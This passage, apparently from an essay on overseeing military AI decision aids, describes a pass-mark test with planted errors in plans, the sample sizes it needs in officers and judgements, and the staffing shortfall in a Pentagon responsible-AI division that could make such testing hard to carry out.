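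A simple pass mark needs far fewer people. Suppose an aid should fail if officers accept 20% or more of the planted errors. A test with about 83 judgements has an 80% chance of passing an aid whose true rate is 10%, and only a 5% chance of passing one whose true rate is 20%. If each officer sees five wrong plans, the test takes 24 officers when ρ is 0.1 and 37 when it is 0.3. An armed force could run it after every major update and save the larger comparison for when it first buys the software. The pass mark can't show whether the explanation helped, but a commander may care more about how many bad plans officers accept than about why they accept them.

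Someone would have to run these tests. According to KJZZ, the Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. A military without enough people to run tests might be tempted to ask for written explanations from its decision aids instead, since anyone can check whether an aid provides them.
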